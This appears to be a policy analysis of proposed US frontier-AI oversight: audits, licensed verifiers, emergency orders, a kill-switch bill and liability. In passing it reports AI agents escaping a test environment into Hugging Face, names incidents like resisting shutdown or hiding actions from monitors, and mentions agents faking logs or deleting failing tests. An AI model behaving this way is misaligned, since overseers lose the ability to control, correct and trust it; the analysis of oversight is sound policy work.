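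Commerce could next require developers to run the same alignment tests and publish the results, without yet setting a passing score. After several generations of models, officials would know which scores predicted trouble in real use and could set limits for the most serious behaviour. Commerce might never take that last step, but a deadline to either propose a limit or explain publicly why it can't would make this less likely.

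The industry may set its own standards first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that it would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments, and that some in the industry doubt CAISI has the expertise or money to examine the most complex models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

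Such benchmarks could gain legal force without the government adopting them. The FRONTIER Act requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it incorporates widely accepted industry practices, and to follow that framework. Developers already draw on outside standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. If three of the largest developers agree on a weak alignment benchmark before Commerce has its own, that benchmark may become the accepted practice that auditors and courts use.

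## Audits and licensed verification organizations

A safety standard does little unless someone outside the company checks whether the company meets it. Lawmakers have proposed outside *compliance audits* to check whether a developer follows its own framework, and outside *adequacy assessments* to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to ask every new model 20 virology questions before release and a senior manager to look at the score. The latest model answers 18 correctly, the manager looks at the score, and the company releases the model. An auditor would find full compliance, but an assessor would ask whether 20 questions can detect a dangerous ability and what score would have stopped the release. Because no score would have stopped it, the company should fail the assessment.

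A developer with a good framework can also get a bad audit result. For example, a careful developer might promise to repeat all its tests after every update, then skip them once for a minor change to how the model formats dates. The auditor would have to record a breach, even if the company's safeguards are excellent.

King compares the two jobs to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes more work. The comparison is fair when a framework contains specific promises, but vague ones are harder to audit. In OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project, for example, an auditor would first have had to decide what the company's ambiguous sentence required.

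### State laws and New York's bill

Illinois has the first state audit requirement. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year starting in 2028. They must also have a safety framework starting that year, so the first auditors will probably have only a short record to examine.

California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit, but the state has started to regulate AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes California's new laws as creating a validation process for AI auditors.

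SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, in the version that the Assembly passed in 2025, required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires. It also let the public report auditors' misconduct.

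Vetting auditors matters for frontier safety only if frontier developers have to hire them, which SB 53 doesn't require. California's vetting process could still be useful in Illinois, because many of the same companies will need auditors there in 2028.

New York's RAISE Act has no audit requirement either. A11636, a bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received on 29 July, would add one. It was still pending in early December and will lapse when the legislature's term ends this month. Congress could block a later version by passing the FRONTIER Act, whose July text would bar new state duties on third-party audits, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

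Under A11636, a large developer would hire a *third party verifier* every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public or the government conflicted with the verifier's findings. It would identify any parts of the framework that need more clarity or detail before anyone can judge compliance.

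That last task would make vague frameworks less attractive to companies, because a verifier could publicly report that a particular promise can't be checked. But the verifier still wouldn't judge whether the framework was good enough.

### Compliance audits in the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require a large developer to hire an auditor within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of becoming large if that is later. The developer would then need an audit every year. The auditor would need demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but would not need a license.

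The auditor could see all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer could make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for a file that explains how to get around a safeguard, but an auditor without notes would struggle to write a detailed finding or defend it later. The bill requires the restrictions on licensed organizations to be reasonable, but it doesn't require this of the restrictions on auditors.

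The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. It must also describe and explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether a senior employee has enough authority to enforce the framework. The bill doesn't define substantial compliance. Whether a developer that ran 199 of 200 promised tests has substantially complied should depend on which test it skipped.

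Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The bill is inconsistent about who would receive the full text. Its general rule on redactions would send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the audit provision would give the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access only to the redacted version. Denying the Attorney General the full report is odd, because the Attorney General would bring any federal enforcement case.

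### Licensed organizations for the largest developers

A very large developer would need both an annual audit and an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to make adequacy assessments. The June draft would have had licensed auditors check safety plans every six months under CAISI's oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill moves oversight to the new Under Secretary.

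| | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment | New York A11636 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire | Large developers | Very large developers | Large developers, as New York defines them |
| Who can do the work | A competent third party | An organization with a Commerce licence | Any third party until 2029, then only those the state has accredited |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months | Every year |
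| Limits on access | Security protocols, including restrictions on notes and copies | Reasonable protocols, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information | For a state office to decide |
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | Yes | For Commerce to decide | Yes |
| Who publishes the findings | The developer, within 30 days | The developer, within 30 days | The verifier, within 60 days |

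#### Getting a licence

An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them current, and how it would recommend corrective action and check that the developer carried it out. It would also list its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of its staff.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's acceptable-risk test. Expert panels could advise on particular risks, but the government would still need considerable technical knowledge of its own to judge the applicants' methods.

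The duty to hire an IVO would start a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, Commerce would have until 28 December to write the licensing rules. If it then licensed the first such IVO on 1 April 2028, very large developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until October 2029. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never start.

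#### What happens after an assessment

The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to disclose in its report any important limits on that access. "Systems" presumably includes the models themselves. The bill doesn't specify whether an IVO could fine-tune a model or test it without safeguards, which it might need to do to find hidden abilities.

A routine assessment would then lead to the following steps:

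1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommended corrective actions.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the main findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

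Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time makes it harder for the developer to negotiate the wording first, though the developer and the IVO could still discuss drafts. If a state attorney general thought the public version left out too much, the Under Secretary could review the redactions.

If the IVO decided between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. If a model failed the acceptable-risk test in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order.

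The bill is weak on less urgent failures. If an IVO finds that a developer's safeguards are inadequate but that disaster isn't imminent, the developer must reply in writing, though apparently it could reply that it will do nothing. The IVO would call the reply inadequate and the Under Secretary would learn of the problem, but the developer could keep selling the model.

The verification section penalizes failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file reports, but not failing the assessment itself. The Under Secretary is supposed to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close the gap, but the penalty clause doesn't mention breaches of those rules.

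Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. One simple way would be a daily fine that starts if the developer misses a deadline for fixing a problem. The developer should be able to appeal, because the IVO might be wrong.

#### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it seriously departed from the plan, if it lost its independence from the industry, or if its methods became obsolete.

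An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to meet the acceptable-risk test, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrective action that the developer failed to take. This would give IVOs a strong reason to put their doubts in writing, but it might also encourage them to recommend long lists of precautions to protect their licences.

### The White House Accord

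The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* is a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which made safety commitments at the White House in 2023, are not on the list.

Crowell & Moring describe four layers of control:

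- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the internal team and the auditor and receives their reports.

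The auditor's task is closer to checking compliance than to assessing adequacy. An auditor could confirm that an alarm works as designed without asking whether it would catch an agent that fakes its own logs. The board committee is potentially more useful, because if an auditor reports only to the managers responsible for a release, those managers may not pass on bad news.

The Accord has no legal force of its own, and the signatories suggest only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. No signatory appears to have announced an audit under the Accord by early December. Without a public deadline or a promise to publish the results, outsiders can't easily tell whether an audit is late or is being kept confidential.

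The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring think this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A federal law requiring audits would reduce the antitrust risk, since each company could comply without making an agreement with its competitors.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) and Crowell & Moring. Its leaders are:

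- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office.

The group has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others and report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its task does not include supervising the Accord's audits. Ferguson's position is awkward because his agency is investigating some of the companies the group will consult. The report will go to a Congress that Democrats control, and the group could make it more useful by including which signatories have hired an auditor and what the auditors found.

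### Embedded evaluators

Some developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei proposed this in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it whether or not others followed. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

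An *embedded evaluator* has continuing access, while an auditor usually arrives after the decisions it examines have been made. Suppose a company starts using a model internally in January, trains a successor with it in April and retires it in October. An auditor who visits in December can only read the records. An embedded evaluator could have objected in January, or at least kept a separate record of what staff knew at the time.

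Embedded evaluators also face pressure to get along with the company's staff. Sharing an office with a development team may lead them to see its problems from the team's point of view, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement after a critical report. Their usefulness therefore depends heavily on the terms of access, and would be much lower under limits like those on METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

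A good agreement would let the evaluator choose what to examine, speak directly to the board and publish its conclusions after removing sensitive details. It would also run for a fixed term, so the company couldn't end it early because it disliked a finding. Congress could allow an IVO to station staff inside a developer as part of its ongoing assessment. The FRONTIER Act's access rules seem broad enough to permit this, but they don't require it.

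### The case for private verifiers

Rep. Liccardo told Saxena's outlet that third-party auditing already has support from both large developers and safety advocates. The two groups may have different kinds of audit in mind. A compliance audit requires some money and staff time from a developer, while an adequacy assessment could lead it to delay its most valuable product.

Supporters' first argument for the IVO model is speed. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, agrees with King that Congress should set the goal and let specialists choose the tests. He says that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". But a federal agency could also choose and revise tests, so this argument doesn't show that the specialists should be private.

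The main argument for private specialists is their expertise. King expects IVOs to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and people from the world's AI safety institutes. Government agencies would struggle to match the pay. A developer that barely passed the very large tier's spending test would spend about $3.3 billion a year on development. Paying an IVO $20 million, more than CAISI's whole appropriation, would take about 0.6% of that.

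Supporters also expect competition to improve the methods. King traces this idea to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete over how best to meet them. King argues that each verifier would build a track record, and that developers would avoid any with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or overpriced.

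Competition among verifiers would probably improve speed and price, but its effect on rigour would depend on what developers want. A developer with strong safeguards might want a strict verifier because customers and insurers would trust the result, while one with weak safeguards would want a lenient verifier. Competition would therefore help safety only if something discouraged leniency.

In the FRONTIER Act, that would mainly be the threat of losing a licence. The threat works well against an IVO that skips promised tests, but less well against one that underestimates a rare disaster. Suppose an IVO approves safeguards at two developers, each of which has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster every year. The chance that neither causes one in five years is

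(499/500)^10 ≈ 98%.

The IVO would probably keep a clean record despite its bad judgment. But the Under Secretary wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, because the bill allows them to order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If a second organization regularly repeated some of the work, careless IVOs would be much more likely to be caught.

The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would risk a claim for billions of dollars. But this immunity covers even gross negligence, which is hard to reconcile with Fathom's description of verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes. A cap on damages would give IVOs more reason to be careful than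 immunity does.

### The objections

#### Developers pay and choose their verifiers

A very large developer would hire an IVO of its choice. There may be fewer than ten such developers, so each would be an important customer. If an IVO had two clients paying similar fees, losing one would roughly halve its income, and both the IVO and the client would know this during a difficult assessment.

A developer could also shop around. Suppose its safeguards are inadequate, and three IVOs each have a 30% chance of wrongly approving them. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one would approve is

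1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%.

The developer wouldn't need a formal assessment from all three. Preliminary conversations about methods might tell it enough.

The bill's conflict-of-interest rules deal with some of this. For compliance audits, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the worst arrangements, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. It is also unclear whether a profitable consulting contract between the two would count as a financial interest.

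Most of the rules for IVOs have not been written yet. Commerce would have to write conflict-of-interest requirements, make IVOs report their funding and revenue, and require them to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. It could ban fees that depend on the result, but the bill doesn't explicitly require it to. It would also have to decide how an organization that earns most of its money from AI companies can be independent of the AI industry.

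*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) compares AI oversight with accounting. It calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward, but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill gives auditors access to a developer's records but doesn't specify which decisions the developer must record, so an auditor can't check why a company released a model if the company didn't record its reasons.

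Accounting rules also offer some remedies. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors of public companies from selling many consulting services to the same clients. It required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created an oversight board to inspect auditors' work. The FRONTIER Act could include these rules fairly easily, and the independent board committees in the White House Accord could hire the auditors.

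A stronger remedy would be for Commerce to choose the IVO instead of the developer. Commerce could collect a fee from each very large developer, assign the developer an IVO for a fixed term and pay the IVO itself. Developers could no longer reward leniency, although IVOs would also have less reason to compete on price. Commerce could partly preserve competition by assigning more work to the IVOs whose findings held up best when others tried to reproduce them.

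#### Few organizations are qualified

Rep. Gottheimer said on 17 November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. Without clearances, an IVO couldn't examine results from the NSA's classified benchmark, so it might have to judge a developer's cyber safeguards without the government's best evidence.

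Qualified assessors could also be scarce, because an assessor needs to understand model training, cybersecurity, biology and how large companies make decisions. Many people with that knowledge work for AI developers, used to work for them or own their shares. If Commerce interpreted independence strictly, it might have very few applicants. A looser interpretation would allow more applicants but would also let people assess their former colleagues.

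The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, so a general auditing firm could hire a specialist laboratory to test biological risks. The IVO would remain responsible for the work, and the subcontractor would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and qualifications. Subcontracting should make it easier to form an IVO, but it wouldn't increase the number of specialists.

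The deadline for hiring makes the shortage worse. Once Commerce licensed a single IVO with room for one client, every very large developer would have a year to hire a licensed IVO, even if no others had appeared. It would be fairer to start that year only when Commerce found enough capacity for all of these developers. Congress could add a final deadline so that a shortage couldn't postpone assessments forever.

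The bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, report on the IVO market every year. The report would cover how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. It would also recommend changes.

This would be a useful warning system, but the GAO couldn't license another IVO or discipline a bad one. In the example above, its first report would be due in July 2028, nine months before any developer had to hire an IVO. It could describe a shortage, but would have little evidence of how IVOs behave when a major client dislikes their findings. The report also wouldn't cover the unlicensed auditors who do compliance audits.

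#### The methods are unsettled

Compliance auditors can use familiar methods, such as comparing promises with records, interviewing staff and checking that controls work. The FRONTIER Act's reference to "generally accepted auditing approaches" is reasonable for that work, but there is no generally accepted way to decide whether a frontier model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same developer. Supporters can argue that the field will learn from these differences which methods work, and that Congress shouldn't choose a method too early. But the field can learn this only if the results are comparable. IVOs with different benchmarks, clients and redactions might publish reports for several years without anyone finding out which of them was right.

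Commerce could improve this by using its minimum requirements for assessments to have every IVO run a small common set of tests alongside its own methods and state which assumptions most affected its conclusion. Commerce could also occasionally have two IVOs assess the same developer without seeing each other's work. If their risk estimates differed widely, the government would at least know to place little confidence in either, and the IVOs would have to explain the difference.

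## Powers to stop or restrict a model, and liability for harm

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but someone else needs the power to act on the report. American lawmakers have proposed four tools for this. A *licence* is permission a developer must obtain before releasing a model. An *emergency order* is a government instruction to suspend or restrict a model. A *shutdown capability* is a technical means to switch off a model, which a law can require the developer to maintain. *Liability* makes a developer pay for harm after it happens.

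| Tool | When it takes effect | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Before release | The developer must show that the model meets the standard |
| Emergency order | Whenever the government sees a danger | The government must justify the order, at least at first |
| Shutdown capability | During an incident | The developer must show that it can stop the model; the government must establish that there is a reason to |
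| Liability | After harm | The injured person usually must prove that the developer was at fault, or its product defective, and that this caused the harm |

The burden of proof matters a lot because the evidence about frontier models is so limited. When experts can't agree on how dangerous a model is, a licensing rule keeps it off the market, while a rule that requires the government to prove danger allows it to stay on sale.

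Licensing has had prominent supporters. Sam Altman recommended it to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Sens. Blumenthal and Hawley included it in an outline for legislation that September. Congress has not enacted it, and Executive Order 14409 rules it out for the government's voluntary reviews. Requiring a license lets the government stop a model before copies spread, but an official can then block a model by not answering the application.

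### California's SB 1047

California came close to enacting a stronger law in 2024. SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first bill, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. Developers would have had to:

- write a safety protocol, secure the model and build a way to shut it down before training began;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
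- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would have had developers judge the risk of their own models rather than apply for a license, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that a developer had broken the law. After late amendments, the largest penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. These were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $300 million of computing, the caps would have been $30 million and $90 million respectively, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

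OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

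These objections don't fully explain what California did next. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of how customers use a model. The main difference is that it requires much less of developers. It kept the published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown capability and the audits. It also gives no official the power to order a dangerous model off the market. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that banned unreasonably risky releases, but the amended RAISE Act dropped that ban. Illinois has brought back audits.

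### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the federal government stopped two models without a new statute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June. The directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company said it couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

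Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Officials had acted on an Amazon researcher's warning, passed on by Amazon's chief executive, that a user could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, according to Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find without one.

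On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. He explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but another developer couldn't apply that as a test to its own model.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The June letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

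Commerce has a fairly strong case for controlling model weights, because someone who receives the weights has the technology itself. It is much less clear that a model's answer to a foreigner's question counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce doesn't already have it.

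Commerce could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Another problem is that the letter relied on a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country. Members of Congress also asked, in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that the statute requires for interim controls.

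A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on the main questions less likely. The export statute also exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Existing law therefore probably lets Commerce stop a developer from sending weights abroad, but it gives no clear power over Americans' use of a model in the United States. The episode shows that a legally doubtful order can still take a model off the market, in this case for 18 days. The government may not need an order, since DW reports that it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

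### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House would replace such improvisation with a set procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover every frontier developer, including a laboratory with no revenue, and an order could apply to particular users, purposes or features instead of the whole model.

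The procedure has six steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of the risk, perhaps after a referral from a licensed verification organization.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
3. The Secretary issues a *provisional order*, which lasts up to 45 days.
4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must disclose all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
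5. The Secretary can then issue a *final order*, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding, but there is no limit on the number of renewals.
6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer waits until 11 March to request a hearing, the decision is due by 10 April. A final order issued that day would last until 9 July, so the model could be unavailable for 130 days before the first renewal. The Secretary must lift the order earlier if the danger ends, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

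The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase as a standard for suspending contractors and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary's burden would be fairly light. A developer that challenged the order in court would have to show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court paused it.

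Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but a 45-day suspension could still ruin a product launch.

The definition of "imminent" is also loose. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of harm. Read literally, a risk that exists today is "present" even if the harm would not occur for ten years. A court would probably require some urgency, but Congress could easily make that explicit by referring to harm that is likely within a stated period.

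Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The leading companies could pay that for one violation and still profit from a popular model. The criminal penalty is a stronger deterrent, because anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill counts a model's help with a cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available". Under that test, an order in the Fable dispute should fail if it was based on flaws that other public models could also find, as Anthropic claimed, but it might stand if the technique gave access to much stronger abilities. The bill would also have required Commerce to disclose its evidence at a hearing, whereas Anthropic said in June that it had received only verbal evidence.

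The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would help prevent a repeat of the June letter, but it applies only when that risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. An official who cited foreign espionage instead could still try to use export law.

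### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if they offer it through a hosted service or something similar. Reps. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

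The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include resisting a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | June 2026 export letter |
|---|---|---|---|
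| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary |
| What must be true | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | An incident has occurred | Commerce considers the export a national security risk |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit in the text | Until further notice |
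| First way to object | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | A petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days | A licence application |
| Maximum daily civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation | $20 million | Set by export law, with no daily rate in the letter |

The Kill Switch Act gives companies a faster answer to their petitions than the FRONTIER Act does and lets them go straight to a federal appeals court, but a petition fails if the department doesn't respond. Orders under the bill have no expiry date, and it doesn't specify how much evidence the department needs.

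The department can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, which is a serious limit. If testers found that a model could help design a pathogen, the department could not act until an incident occurred. The definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator didn't intend, with no minimum harm, so an agent that deletes a failing test to finish its task might qualify. Any order would still have to be proportionate.

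The bill might not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI was testing its agents when they escaped. The department could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The sponsors could settle this by adding that the exclusion ends when a model affects an outside system.

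If Congress passed both bills, they could also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorizes action against an imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly refers to the Act's emergency powers. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to them. If Congress fixed this, the bills would work well together, since the FRONTIER Act deals with dangers found in advance and the Kill Switch Act ensures that a company can carry out an order.

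### The Senate negotiators' draft

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Sens. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to override some state laws.

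A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that, under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The company might therefore have to show, before anyone was hurt, that it had been careful, whereas in ordinary negligence cases the victim has to prove that the company was careless.

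*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the reports on 14 September, when no text was public. They come from unnamed Senate aides and a lobbyist. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court, but it is unclear whether the block would take effect before the court ruled. If it did, the company would lose sales throughout the case. If the government had to obtain a court order first, it would bear the burden of proof and the disadvantage of delay.

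Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he might veto such a bill. Any version introduced in the new Congress will also depend more on Democratic support.

### Liability after harm

People can already sue AI developers under state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The parties later settled, so the case didn't establish how courts should apply product liability law to AI in general.

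The main federal liability proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Sens. Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. For most design claims, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Sen. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published enough about their models. Both bills lapse on 3 January.

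A developer that expects to be held liable for harm has a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions itself, so the government doesn't have to predict which ones will work. But a disaster can cost far more than the developer owns, which weakens that incentive. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can lose only what it has:

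1/100 × $1 billion = $10 million.

A $50 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth its cost to society, but not to the company. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to offer enough cover. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also proposes punitive damages when a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Companies would then pay for their risks while they still had money, although courts would have to estimate how close each event came to catastrophe.

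### A dangerous model with published weights

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model in January. By April, 200,000 people have downloaded them, and researchers have discovered that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, though nobody has used it for that yet.

A licence would have helped only if the government's tests had found the problem before January. Revoking the licence in April would stop the developer from offering the model but wouldn't remove the 200,000 copies.

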